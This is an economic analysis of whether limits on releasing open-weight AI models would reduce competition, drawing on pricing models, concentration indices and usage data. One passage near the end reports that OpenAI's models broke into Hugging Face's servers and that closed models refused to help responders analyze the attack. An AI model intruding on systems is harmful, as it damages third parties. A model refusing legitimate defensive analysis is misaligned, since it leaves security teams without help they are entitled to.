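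People usually find a statement more credible when it goes against the speaker's interest, and Amodei's admission that a ban would shield American AI companies deserves some of that added credibility. But he gave up little by making it, since he was rejecting the ban anyway. OpenAI and Google also gave up very little by signing a letter that committed them to nothing, after their absence became embarrassing. In any case, motives are a poor guide to effects. A company that sincerely fears a catastrophe can propose a rule that drives out its competitors, and the market would end up just as concentrated as if the company had acted out of greed.

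## How could a limit on release reduce competition?

A limit on release could reduce competition in four ways, though a given rule may do so in only one of them. Compliance can cost a small developer proportionally more than a large one. Some duties are impossible to meet once a developer has released its weights. Without a cheap open substitute, closed labs may be able to charge more. Companies that host or adapt open models would lose the product they build on.

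### Costs that don't depend on size

Suppose testing, documentation and reporting cost every developer $10 million a year. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and 20 percent for one that takes in $50 million. Large companies have a similar advantage in development costs, which they can spread over more customers, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025). In *Old Moats for New Models*, Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj argue that companies with established safety systems have an advantage in efficiency and credibility, so strict requirements might extend their lead. They cite the precedent of European privacy law, after which web services became more concentrated.

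A fixed cost reduces competition by making some companies leave the market and deterring others from entering. It gives the remaining companies no direct reason to raise prices, because it doesn't grow with each sale.

This effect is probably weak at the frontier. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* put the cost of developing a state-of-the-art model at up to hundreds of millions of dollars, and a company that can raise $500 million for training can probably raise another $10 million for testing. The added cost would be much harder on small developers, especially those that retrain somebody else's open model. If each of them had to repeat the original developer's tests, the industry would pay the $10 million again for every major modification. Exemptions for small companies and minor changes would remove most of that burden.

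A large company that can afford the cost could also stop publishing weights. *Competing for the Future of AI* (Jamison and Yu, 2026) uses data from Hugging Face to estimate that the short-term benefits of openness to companies cover less than half of its costs in the same period. In the paper's account, companies publish anyway because outside developers build on the model and the owner learns from their work to improve the next one. If so, openness is an investment with a delayed return, and an extra cost per release could make it unattractive even to a rich company. The estimate is preliminary and depends on how the costs of openness were calibrated, so the finding that costs exceed short-term benefits is more reliable than the exact fraction.

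### Duties that require control of the model

Ben Brooks pointed out that some duties assume a developer still controls its model after release. A developer's size matters much less for these duties. Suppose a law required developers to withdraw a dangerous model within 72 hours of an official order. A closed lab could comply, though it would lose some sales while the model was offline. An open-weight developer could not comply once other people had copies, however much it spent, and this would be as true of Meta as of a start-up with ten employees. Neither an exemption for small companies nor a subsidy would therefore enable large open-weight developers to comply.

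A developer's natural response to a limit on release is to keep its next model closed. This reduces competition in a way that a count of developers would not show, because the developer stays in the market. It may have the same number of customers, but they can now get the model only from that developer and its chosen partners.

Rules can reduce competition even before they become law. In the formal model in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a developer can become more open later but not less open. A closed lab can wait to see whether a duty to recall models becomes law and then comply. A developer considering open release has to guess beforehand, because it could not comply if the duty covered copies already in circulation. Lawmakers could remove much of this risk by applying such duties only to future releases, or to copies the developer still controls.

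### The price ceiling

Anyone with suitable hardware can sell access to a model with published weights, subject to its license, so competition among hosts should push the price toward the cost of running it. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, Taboga (2026) argues that no single vendor set the price of R1, an open-weight model DeepSeek released in January 2025, and that the cost of renting AI chips limited what anyone could charge for it.

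Suppose hosts sell an open model for $1 per unit of work, and a closed model is worth $6 more to the buyer because it makes fewer mistakes. If the closed model costs more than $7, the buyer is better off with the open one. Even if only one company sells a closed model, it can't charge more than $7 without losing the buyer.

Suppose the open model's work was worth $10 to the buyer, so the closed model's is worth $16, and the closed model costs $2 to run. Once the open model is gone, a lab with no competitors can charge almost $16. If two labs have equally good models and customers can switch freely, the labs will undercut each other until the price is close to $2. In that case the $7 ceiling never mattered, because competition had already pushed the price well below it. But some buyers still lose. Someone with simple tasks, for whom the closed model is worth only 50 cents more than the open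 one, would have bought the open model for $1 and now has to pay $2.

Most real markets fall between these extremes because rival models differ and customers have preferences. *Market Signal Injection* (2026), a paper on attacks against AI pricing software, gives benchmark prices for a standard textbook market in which products are equally good on average, buyers' tastes differ, and each unit costs 1 to supply. Three competing firms charge 1.37, two competing firms charge 1.47, and two firms acting as a monopoly charge 1.92. These prices all include a margin, but competing hosts would sell an open model at roughly cost. The first row of this table uses the same formulas, with the open model as a third product priced at 1.

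| Price of the closed models | The two closed labs compete | The two closed labs price as one |
|---|---|---|
| Open model on sale at cost | 1.31 | 1.36 |
| No open model | 1.47 | 1.92 |

In the table, removing the open model raises the closed price by 13 percent if the labs compete and by 41 percent if they coordinate. Two labs can gain only about 4 percent by coordinating while a good open model is available, compared with 31 percent once it is gone. On these assumptions, buyers benefit modestly from the open model when the closed labs compete, and much more when they coordinate. An open model of lower quality would protect buyers less.

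Most proposed limits would leave some open models on the market. If a rule blocks the strongest open model but permits an older one that is worth $2 less to the buyer and also costs $1, the ceiling on the closed model's price in the first example rises from $7 to $9. That ceiling keeps rising as the closed models improve and the permitted one does not.

Switching costs also raise the ceiling on what a closed lab can charge. Taboga lists several sources of these costs, including connections to other software, stored conversation histories and internal tests that a company has tuned to one model's behavior. If moving would cost an existing customer the equivalent of $3 per unit, the closed lab could charge that customer up to $10. Some customers still move, such as Lindy, an AI assistant company that abandoned Anthropic's Claude Sonnet for an open DeepSeek model, according to Wilson Center's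 *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI*. Taboga reports that Lindy moved all its traffic to save several million dollars. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) finds measurable price cuts after each major open release, which is some evidence that closed developers respond to the threat of losing customers.

### Losing the companies that host and adapt open models

The price ceiling depends on several companies hosting the model. When Moonshot launched Kimi K3, it was the only seller because it had not yet published the weights. Taboga reports that Moonshot charged roughly half as much as OpenAI did for GPT-5.6 Sol, but far more than Zhipu did for GLM-5.2, a slightly weaker open model. A developer has no reason to price its model at cost while it is the only seller, even if it plans to publish the weights later.

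Hosting is one of several businesses that open weights make possible. According to Taboga, a usable AI service also needs software that guides the model through a task, tools the model can use, current information, and guarantees about reliability and data. Independent companies can supply any of these for an open model. Brookings notes that open-weight companies earn money by adapting models for particular customers, hosting them, and selling agents that carry out tasks. A closed lab also builds such products, but it will build only a limited number, and it decides who else can build them on its model.

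If open models disappeared, hosts would have nothing to sell unless a closed lab chose them as partners. Companies that adapt models could still build on closed ones, but they would often be buying from a competitor. The coding tool Cursor, for example, combines models from several developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which both sell their own coding tools. A supplier in that position can raise the access fee, limit what the customer may build, or study how people use the customer's product and then copy it. Azoulay and colleagues compare this power to the power smartphone makers have over developers in their app stores. It could weaken competition in applications even while the labs competed hard over models.

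Many developers can depend on one set of weights. In March 2023, someone posted Meta's Llama model online without permission, about a week after Meta had begun accepting requests for access. By the end of that year, according to Azoulay and colleagues, 30 percent of the large language models introduced by start-ups and academic groups were built on Llama or its direct descendants. The developers of these models relied on an original model that Meta alone had paid to create.

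Limits on who may use open models can also hurt their developers. Jamison and Yu summarize earlier theoretical work by Leisten, in which publishing a model is profitable when its developer can earn enough from related services such as hosting. Jamison and Yu themselves estimate that much of the return comes from what the owner learns from outside users. A rule that leaves publication legal but bans use by government contractors, for example, would shrink both kinds of return. The loss might be small for a Chinese developer with customers all over the world, but an American company that planned to rely on federal contracts could decide not to publish at all.

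### What the concentration index would show

Suppose four suppliers have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is 40² + 30² + 20² + 10², or 3,000. Suppose also that the smallest is the open-weight supplier, and a rule removes it from the market. If its customers move to the other three in proportion to their size, the shares become 44.4, 33.3 and 22.2 percent, and the index rises to about 3,580.

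The index rises whichever supplier the customers switch to. It reaches 3,800 if they all choose the largest supplier and 3,400 if they all choose the smallest one left. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a rise of more than 100 points is significant. That guideline is for judging mergers, so it would not make the rule unlawful, but removing a supplier with a tenth of the market would raise the index as much as a merger that the authorities would examine closely.

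The index and the price can move separately. If the three remaining labs sell interchangeable models and compete hard for customers, the price may hardly change even though the index has risen by 580. Alternatively, the open supplier may close its model and keep its 10 percent share. The index then stays at 3,000, even though the hosts and the price ceiling disappear.

### A model of openness rules

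*A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (Qiu, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) studies how a developer reacts when the law treats open and closed models differently. In the paper, a "generalist" owns a general-purpose AI model and a "specialist" adapts it to a particular field. A regulator sets the rules before either acts.

The generalist chooses an openness level ω between 0 and 1. At 1, every component is public and anyone may use it for anything. Values close to 0 describe a closed model, and 0 means no release. The regulator's threshold θ defines how open a model must be to count as open-source. A generalist that stays below θ incurs a penalty p, which represents the duties that open models are exempt from under laws such as the EU's AI Act.

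Play then has three steps. The two companies bargain over δ, the generalist's share of the revenue from a closed model. The generalist chooses ω. Finally, the specialist decides how far to improve the model, from its initial performance α₀ to a final performance α₁, which also determines the revenue. The payoffs are:

Generalist: [εω + δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − α₀ω − cα₁(1 − ω) − p, with p due only if ω < θ

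Specialist: [1 − δ(1 − ω)]α₁ − (α₁ − α₀)²/ω − cα₁ω

As openness, ω, rises, the generalist trades its bargained share of revenue for a reputational benefit, ε. It also pays more to document and release the model, but less to run it, because running costs, c, move to the specialist. The specialist keeps more of the revenue and can improve the model more cheaply. Because the cost of improvement is divided by ω, a nearly closed model is almost impossible for an outsider to improve.

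Without regulation, generalists with strong models tend to keep them closed, because those models are profitable enough without outside help. Generalists with weak models often choose partial openness so that specialists will improve the models. Data on actual releases fit this pattern. In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) found that companies are less likely to publish a model the further it outperforms its rivals, though large technology companies are more likely to publish than others.

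The effect of a penalty depends on its size and on the threshold. The generalist is indifferent between staying closed and just meeting the threshold when

p = θ(δ + α₀/α₁ − ε − c)α₁

A stricter definition of open source normally needs a larger penalty to be effective. If the penalty is too small, the generalist pays it and keeps its model closed. If both the penalty and the threshold are very high, the generalist withdraws from the market. Regulation can work between these extremes. When the initial model is weak, some rules leave both companies better off, because the specialist's improvements create enough extra revenue for both. When the initial model is strong, openness rules mostly transfer income from the generalist to the specialist, although performance still improves.

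This model is only indirect evidence about release limits, because it describes a government that rewards openness by penalizing closed models. Its equations suggest that, if the revenue split stays fixed, adding a cost to open models would change the generalist's choice exactly as much as cutting the penalty on closed ones by the same amount. Developers who were nearly indifferent between open and closed release would close their models, and specialists would do less with them. But the model contains only one general-purpose developer, so it cannot show whether a market of many developers would become more concentrated. It also leaves out safety risks, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge.

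### When compulsory openness backfires

Xu and colleagues include a competitor. In the November 2026 version of their paper, an established developer chooses a high or low fee, decides how open to make its model, and sells it to a "deployer", a company that adapts it for the public. In the next period, a second developer enters with a rival model and a low fee.

Openness helps the established developer at first but hurts it later. It lowers the cost of adapting the model, so the deployer uses it more and pays more in fees. But the deployer can reuse some of the published tools and information with the rival's model, which makes leaving easier. Experience encourages the deployer to stay, because after a year of learning how a model behaves, it can adapt the next version at lower cost. The deployer stays if kQ ≥ η, where Q is how much it used the model in the first period, k is how much each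 unit of use lowers the cost of further adaptation, and η is the established developer's openness.

The paper derives three strategies from this condition. When experience counts for little, the developer charges the high fee, opens the model fully and accepts that it will lose the customer (Harvest). When experience matters more, it keeps the high fee but restricts openness to hold on to the customer (Defend). When experience matters a great deal, it charges the low fee to encourage heavy use (Dominate). The customer then learns so much about the model that the developer can be more open than under Defend, though not fully open.

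A law that requires full openness helps under Defend, because the fee stays the same and adaptation gets cheaper. Under Dominate it can do harm, because the developer offered a low fee only because it expected to keep the customer. Once the law makes that impossible, the developer switches to the high fee. The customer then gets a more open model at a higher price and may use it less.

Under the paper's formulas, with the values used for its main illustrations and k at 0.26, compulsory openness cuts the deployer's work on the model in the first period from 5.4 to 3.1 units. Work in the second period rises only from 13.6 to 14.1, and total welfare falls by about 3 percent. However, k can range from 0 to about 0.267 in this example, and the law reduces welfare only when k is above about 0.257, so the "openness trap" occurs in only a small part of the range. It can disappear altogether when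 the deployer's experience carries over to the rival's model.

None of this supports limiting release, because a developer can still choose openness when a government stops requiring it, but not when a government limits it. The condition for keeping the customer, kQ ≥ η, even supports the entrenchment claim. If the law forces η down to zero, the condition always holds and the deployer never leaves. The established developer would still have to match the rival's low fee in the second period, so keeping the deployer would not guarantee a profit. These results assume that the two models are equally capable and that neither developer does further research, which is a large simplification in an industry where the best model changes every few months.

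### Why open models may not prevent concentration

Azoulay and colleagues doubt that openness does much for competition. They start from economist David Teece's 1986 theory that whether an innovator profits depends partly on how easily others can copy the idea, and partly on who controls the other things needed to sell it, which Teece called complementary assets. For example, patents on synthetic insulin's formulation expired more than two decades ago, yet Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate the market through their brands and distribution.

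They identify six such assets in AI: computing power for training, the capacity to serve users, safety and governance systems, benchmarks, private training data, and the feedback that users generate. A company that publishes a model's weights gives away none of them. When Meta released Llama, it still controlled the chips it would use to train the next version. Customers also still adopted closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as Llama spread. The three economists therefore expected a few large companies to control general-purpose models while start-ups built applications on top.

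Stock prices after Kimi K3's launch fit this emphasis on other assets. Taboga notes that shares in Zhipu, which depends heavily on selling its models, fell 35 percent within two days, while Alibaba and Tencent, which develop models but also have other large businesses, lost around 1 percent. Other news moved the markets that week, so the difference can't be attributed to K3 alone.

If Azoulay and colleagues are right, the market would be concentrated even with open models, so removing them would concentrate it less than critics fear. But they thought the best hope for competition was a "rogue" technology giant that gave its models away to weaken its rivals, much as Google did with Android. Android made smartphones cheaper and more varied, although its open license did not lead to many new phone operating systems. Azoulay and colleagues also warned that such a company could later stop giving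 its models away.

Meta, their candidate, has partly done so. Xu and colleagues report that it launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without publishing the weights. Chinese companies have taken over much of that role. The prediction of a tight oligopoly has also not held up especially well so far. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* reports that the concentration index for AI model services fell from 4,558 to a still high 2,086.

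### When the entrenchment claim holds

To concentrate market share, a limit only has to remove an open model that people use and that no similar open model, domestic or foreign, could replace. A rule that applied only to the very strongest models might not do this, since Habibi's results suggest that their developers would usually have kept them private anyway, though Kimi K3 is an exception. A company just behind the leaders has more reason to publish its model, and that model would also do the most to restrain the leaders' prices.

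A limit on release would raise prices only if the open model would have been good enough to draw customers away from closed labs, several hosts could have run it, and the closed labs were not already competing the price down to cost. The claim that limits raise prices is therefore most convincing for a market with two or three closed labs whose customers find it hard to switch. Where five or six labs sell nearly identical models, a limit might make little difference to most buyers.

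A limit could even increase competition among closed labs. In the earlier example, the closed model costs $2 to run and can sell for no more than $7 while the open model is available, so a new lab earns at most $5 per unit. If it expects to sell 100 million units a year, it would earn at most $500 million, too little to cover an annual development budget of $600 million, and it stays out. Without the open model, it might charge $10 and enter. This is a version of Dean Ball's complaint that open weights discourage investment. Azoulay and colleagues also note that a giant that gives its model away reduces the profits available to other model developers and may push innovation toward applications. But under a limit, the new lab still has to pay for training, find customers and obtain the other assets that Azoulay and colleagues list, all without an open model to start from. A limit therefore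 seems more likely to reduce the total number of suppliers than to increase the number of closed labs.

Of the kinds of power closed labs hold, control over permitted uses depends least on price competition, because the labs decide what their models refuse however hard they compete. A customer they all refuse could still retrain an open model or pay another company to do it. If a limit on release removed that option, it would hinder both security teams that need to analyze attacks and customers who are planning them.

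## How much competition do open-weight models provide now?

Open-weight models do a large share of the routine work that companies send to AI models, but they earn a small share of the money. Vercel, a cloud company, runs a gateway that passes its customers' requests to many AI developers. In July 2026, open-weight models accounted for 36 percent of the gateway's tokens and 8.6 percent of the spending, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026). A limit that removed these models would disrupt a lot of use but shift relatively little revenue. People who disagree about market concentration often look at only one of these measures.

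### The 88 percent and the 63 percent

Two widely quoted figures seem to contradict each other. According to one, three companies account for 88 percent of American enterprises' use of AI models. According to the other, Chinese open models account for 63 percent of enterprise use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use hundreds of models through one account.

*2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), a report by the venture-capital firm Menlo Ventures, estimates how enterprises divide their spending through APIs, the interfaces that let a company's software call a model. Open models had 11 percent, down from 19 percent a year earlier, and Chinese open models had about 1 percent. Anthropic had 40 percent, OpenAI 27 and Google 21. The estimates are based on a November 2025 survey by Menlo and a research firm, in which 495 people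 who make decisions about AI at US enterprises said what share of their AI work ran on each model. Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each application and compared them with published financial results where it could.

The three leaders alone add 2,770 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, so this market is highly concentrated by the US agencies' standard. Menlo has invested in both Anthropic and OpenRouter. Ten months after the survey, an employee of Reflection, which develops open-weight models, used the figure to argue for openness in the World Economic Forum's *Open-weight AI* (2026).

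*How to Think About Open Weight Models*, by the industry analyst firm RedMonk, reports that China's open models rose from 4.5 percent of enterprise tokens on OpenRouter in early 2025 to 63 percent in mid-2026. Those figures seem to come from two separate counts. Quartz (2026) gives 4.5 percent as the Chinese share of US companies' tokens in the first half of 2025, but puts the peak at 46 percent as of early July 2026. The 63 percent is hard to trace, but it appears to have spread from a post on X by The Kobeissi Letter, a financial newsletter. According to Webull's *Chinese AI Models Overtake US Rivals*, the post put the Chinese share at 58 percent, after a brief peak of 63 percent in the first week of July. eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026) credits the same one-week figure to GuruFocus, a stock-research site.

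The 63 percent figure describes a single week and covers American companies of any size that use one marketplace. It counts Chinese models whether or not their developers have published the weights.

Measuring usage in dollars instead of tokens resolves most of the apparent conflict. On Vercel's gateway, an open-weight token costs about a sixth as much as the average token from other developers. If the same ratio held on OpenRouter, Chinese models, which account for 63 percent of tokens there, would receive about 22 percent of the spending.

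The two figures also describe different customers. A bank that buys directly from Anthropic counts in Menlo's survey, but those purchases don't appear in OpenRouter's data. In late 2025 OpenRouter was handling just over 1 trillion tokens a day, according to a16z's *State of AI*, while OpenAI's API averaged 8.6 trillion a day in October.

OpenRouter has grown a great deal since then, but it is still fairly small in dollars. Sacra's *OpenRouter growing 29% MoM at $140M/year* estimates its annualized revenue in July 2026 at $140 million. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) puts its fee at 5 to 5.5 percent of what customers spend. These figures imply that customers spend roughly $2.5 billion to $2.8 billion a year through OpenRouter. Menlo estimated that companies had already spent $12.5 billion on model APIs in 2025.

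The figures are also eight months apart. If Menlo repeated its survey today, the Chinese share would very likely exceed 1 percent, although nobody has published a comparable figure.

### Usage since the summer

Open models kept gaining after July. They processed 62 percent of the tokens on Vercel's gateway on August 22, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI*, which warns against treating one gateway as the whole market. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that Chinese models processed 53 percent of the 210 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week ending November 22.

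The true Chinese share is probably higher, because these weekly counts seem to include only the most-used models. In the October 5 to 11 count reported in *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026), Chinese and American models together account for only 106 of 172 trillion tokens. Few of the remaining 66 trillion can have gone to models from other countries.

Far fewer businesses pay for open models than these shares suggest. Fortune's *Chinese open source AI is starting to win over U.S. businesses* (2026) cites spending records from customers of Ramp, a corporate card company. Of those that spent money on AI in July, 6.1 percent paid model-serving platforms, which host open models, up from 4.5 percent in January. This figure may miss businesses that get open models through a large cloud provider or run them on their own servers.

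| Whose use | Period | What the figure measures | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US enterprises in a survey | November 2025 | Estimated API spending on open models | 11% | Tully and colleagues |
| All OpenRouter customers | One week, January 2026 | Tokens, closed models of four leading US labs | 62% | Taboga |
| All OpenRouter customers | One week, July 2026 | Tokens, closed models of the same labs | 23% | Taboga |
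| US companies on OpenRouter | Mid-July 2026 | Tokens, Chinese models | 58% | Fortune (2026) |
| Vercel gateway customers | July 2026 | Tokens, four open-weight labs | 36% | Vercel |
| Vercel gateway customers | July 2026 | Spending at list prices, same labs | 8.6% | Vercel |
| All OpenRouter customers | Week to November 22, 2026 | Tokens, leading Chinese models | 53% | Yicai Global |

Token counts have also become a worse guide to how many people use a model. Agents carry out a task in many steps and reread their own work at each step. They accounted for 79 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in November 2026, up from 19 percent in December 2025, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). One company running agents on a cheap model can use more tokens than thousands of people typing questions.

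Taboga estimates that weekly use of the four US labs' closed models on OpenRouter grew nearly fortyfold even as their share fell, from 0.34 trillion tokens in January 2025 to 13.2 trillion in July 2026. Some of the work that open models do might be too expensive to run on closed models, in which case removing the open models would leave that work undone instead of sending it to Anthropic or OpenAI.

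### Prices and the capability gap

Demirer and colleagues found that open models were about 90 percent cheaper than closed models with the same benchmark scores. Their data cover OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service Azure, mostly in 2025. Competition among hosts is part of the reason. The number of companies selling access to models on OpenRouter rose from 27 to 90 during the year, and more than 20 of them offered some of the open models.

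DeepSeek charges $0.28 per million tokens for its V4 Flash model, while the cheapest outside company hosting it charges $0.18, according to The Economist's *AI labs in the US are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals*. That 36 percent discount is clearer evidence for the value of openness than the price gap between DeepSeek and Anthropic, because a closed model can be cheap too. Taboga cites the research firm Artificial Analysis, whose full set of tests cost $712 to run with Zhipu's open GLM-5.2, $640 with xAI's closed Grok 4.5, $2,437 with Moonshot's Kimi K3, and $5,631 with Anthropic's Fable 5.

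These differences can matter a great deal to a small company. Before Lindy moved to DeepSeek, its Anthropic bill was higher than its payroll, according to Michigan Public's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026).

Estimates of how far open models lag depend on the test. Experts told Michigan Public in July that Chinese models were six to 12 months behind. K3 ranked third on Artificial Analysis's general index when it came out, about level with Claude Opus 4.8, but Anthropic overtook it within days by releasing Opus 5. RedMonk reports a wider gap in practical agent work, with Opus 5 first and K3 tenth on one index.

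RedMonk argues that buyers care more about whether a model meets a fixed standard than about how far it trails the best model. By its account, AI became much more useful with the closed models of November 2025, and comparable open models arrived in April or July 2026, five to eight months later. Buyers who need nothing better than that standard can now choose an open model, however far ahead the closed labs go.

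Open models also compete by accepting some requests that closed models refuse. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, Hugging Face's responders asked leading closed models to analyze the attack, but the models refused because the work looked like hacking. The responders used the open-weight model GLM-5.2 instead. Another low-priced closed model would not have helped them if it had also refused.

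### Why many buyers still pay more

Open models' share of OpenRouter's tokens stayed below 30 percent in 2025, even though they were much cheaper than closed models. *Revealing the Hidden Economics of Open Models in the AI Era* (Nagle, 2025) presents a study by Nagle and Daniel Yue that treats this as a costly mistake, or at least a puzzle. They compared prices, benchmark scores and use on OpenRouter from May to September 2025. Closed models processed about 80 percent of the tokens at an average of $1.86 per million, while open models averaged $0.23 and reached about 90 percent of closed models' performance at release. Nagle and Yue then calculated what users would have spent if they had switched from closed models wherever an open model was both better and cheaper. Average spending would have fallen by more than 70 percent, which they extrapolated to about $25 billion a year across the world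 economy, according to MIT Sloan.

The $25 billion estimate is much less reliable than the price gap. It implies a market of about $35 billion, nearly three times what Menlo thinks companies spent on model APIs in 2025. It also assumes that benchmarks measure everything buyers care about. Banks and hospitals, for example, often need a supplier they can hold liable for failures or data leaks. Nagle is also advising chief economist at the Linux Foundation, which promotes open-source software (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

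Demirer and colleagues interpret the same pattern as a sign that open and closed models differ in ways benchmarks miss. They also estimated how buyers respond to price, using daily price differences among companies that host the same model. A host that cuts its price by 10 percent gains slightly more than 10 percent in use. This is a surprisingly weak response for sellers of an identical model, and it suggests that buyers also care about speed and reliability, or simply don't look at prices every day. (Two of the four authors work at Microsoft and a third at Amazon, which both sell access to open and closed models.)

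*State of AI* (2026), a study of 100 trillion OpenRouter tokens, finds an even weaker relationship between price and use across different models, where a 10 percent lower price is associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. This probably understates how much price matters, because better models tend to be both more expensive and more popular. But the study's broader conclusion, consistent with Vercel's data, is that closed models lead in valuable tasks and open models in high-volume, cheaper ones.

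On Vercel's gateway, price competition has so far been mostly among cheaper models. The average price per token fell 13.6 percent in July, entirely because customers moved work to cheaper models; with June's mix of models, it would hardly have changed. The average Anthropic token cost 4.4 times as much as the average token from other labs, up from 3.4 times in June, yet Anthropic still took 65 percent of all spending. Vercel calculates spending at list prices, so its figures would not reflect private discounts.

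July was also the first month in which open-weight labs took a noticeable share of the gateway's revenue, after receiving less than 4 percent of spending from April to June. Moonshot and Zhipu accounted for more than 90 percent of the increase, and Kimi K3 for much of it. But Moonshot launched K3 on July 16 and published its weights on July 27, so for the first 11 days only Moonshot could supply it. The revenue shows that a new developer can attract demanding customers, but it is weak evidence of what happens to prices once anyone can host such a model.

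Martin Alderson, a software developer, predicts in *Open weights are quietly closing up* that customers would leave in huge numbers if the leading labs raised prices fivefold. This is plausible for simple work. But many customers already pay several times the price of an open model for work they consider difficult, so the threat of leaving must be weaker for that work. If a limit removed open models, buyers with simple, high-volume tasks would probably face the largest price increases, unless cheap closed models such as Grok 4.5 or OpenAI's GPT-5-Nano replaced them.

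The closed labs also faced considerable competition from one another. Anthropic, Google and xAI each led OpenRouter at some point in 2025, and the top model usually kept its place for only a few months. In any given month, though, more than half of the firms that Demirer and colleagues studied used a single model, and most of the rest sent over 90 percent of their work to one. Vercel's customers switched more in 2026, when three quarters of the larger teams changed at least a tenth of their model mix between June and July. Companies that sign up for a gateway are probably unusually willing to switch, since switching takes one line of code.

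### What financial markets expected

Taboga compares how investors reacted to the releases of DeepSeek R1 in January 2025 and K3 in July 2026. He measured how far share prices moved over a few days after each release, without trying to remove the effect of other news. The S&P 500 fell 1.5 percent both times, but different companies had the largest losses.

| Change in price | After DeepSeek R1 | After Kimi K3 |
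|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Index of chip stocks | −9.1% | −5.8% |
| Zhipu | not yet listed | −35.1% |
| MiniMax | not yet listed | −17.1% |
| OpenAI (futures) | no data | −5.0% |
| Anthropic (futures) | no data | −1.8% |

Taboga argues that R1 made investors doubt that the industry would need as many chips as they had expected, because DeepSeek reported very low training costs. K3 was expensive by Chinese standards, so investors mainly learned from it that there was another good supplier. If so, they expected K3 to take much more business from other Chinese developers of open models than from OpenAI or Anthropic.

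That would mean open models compete mostly with one another, which fits the split between cheap and demanding work on Vercel's gateway. But the evidence is weak. Both periods overlapped with company earnings reports, and the second also overlapped with a wider fall in chip stocks and renewed fighting between the US and Iran. The prices for OpenAI and Anthropic come from futures on cryptocurrency exchanges, where there may be little trading.

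*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2026) measured how long-term US government bond yields changed around 47 model releases from late 2022 to 2025, 23 of them open and 24 closed. From 15 trading days before a release to 15 days after, yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points for the median closed release and rose by about the same amount for the median open one. Whether a model's weights were open mattered more to this difference than its performance, its distance from the frontier or, among open models, whether it was Chinese.

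Investors may expect open models to spread the gains from AI more widely, or to make companies borrow more to build their own systems. Either would be relevant to concentration, but Björkegren can't distinguish between them. The result depends on the assumption that developers don't time open and closed releases around different economic news, and in some of his tests the rise around open releases is hard to distinguish from the general trend. Bond yields also don't measure competition, so the study adds little to the argument about release limits beyond weak evidence that investors treat open and closed models differently.

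### Mostly Chinese suppliers

According to RedMonk, the largest and best open-weight models of 2026 came from China, with a few exceptions such as Nvidia's Nemotron and Thinking Machines' Inkling. American companies mostly publish smaller models, such as Google's Gemma and OpenAI's gpt-oss, that run on local hardware. Chinese developers usually release weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American developers often take more than 100 days.

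A US limit could therefore have very different effects depending on whom it binds. If it bound American developers, Nvidia and Google might stop releasing open models, but American companies could still download DeepSeek's. The immediate loss of competition would be small, and an even larger share of open models would come from China. This would hurt organizations that can't use Chinese models, such as the federal agencies covered by the DeepSeek order.

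If the limit applied to American users and hosts, Moonshot could keep publishing its models and companies elsewhere could keep using them. American companies would lose access to the models that handled more than half of their OpenRouter tokens in July. Some could switch to smaller American open models, but companies with harder tasks would mostly have to buy from closed labs. The House chairmen's proposed ban would have this effect on part of the market, since it covers federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

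Vercel's spending figures give a rough estimate of how much open-weight models reduce market concentration. The four open-weight labs it counts (DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu) are all Chinese and receive 8.6 percent of spending. If they vanished and that spending went to the remaining suppliers in proportion to size, the concentration index would rise by more than 800 points. But the index already exceeds 4,400 with the open models available, mostly because Anthropic receives 65 percent of spending. The calculation also assumes that customers would spend the same amount, even though the same tokens would cost them about six times as much.

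This competition is also fragile because it relies on Chinese developers. The Economist notes that Beijing may restrict foreign downloads. Chinese state funding, which according to RedMonk includes an $8 billion national AI fund that helps subsidize the developers, could shrink. An American rule that exempted open weights would not protect buyers against either change.

### Closing without an order

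Companies have been withdrawing from open release without any law requiring it. Meta released some early Llama models on the day it announced them, took 96 days to release a later one, and never released the weights of Behemoth, its largest. It described its Muse Spark model as "not suitable for open sourcing." According to RedMonk, Meta later promised the weights of a smaller version, then announced a newer model before delivering them.

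Others still publish weights but restrict what users can do with them. Alderson reports that Moonshot's license for Kimi K2.6 requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name prominently. Alibaba released the small version of Qwen 3.8-Max under a standard open-source license but put commercial restrictions on the large one. DeepSeek, however, has made its terms more permissive.

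The simplest explanation is cost. In 2025, Matt Garman, who runs Amazon's cloud business, said of AI models, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." Taboga cites estimates that computing costs for older models ranged from $79 million for GPT-4 to $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. DeepSeek reported only $5.6 million for the base model behind R1, but analysts have questioned that figure, which excludes earlier research and failed experiments. Even if it is accurate, companies that can afford many expensive experiments have an advantage that published weights don't remove.

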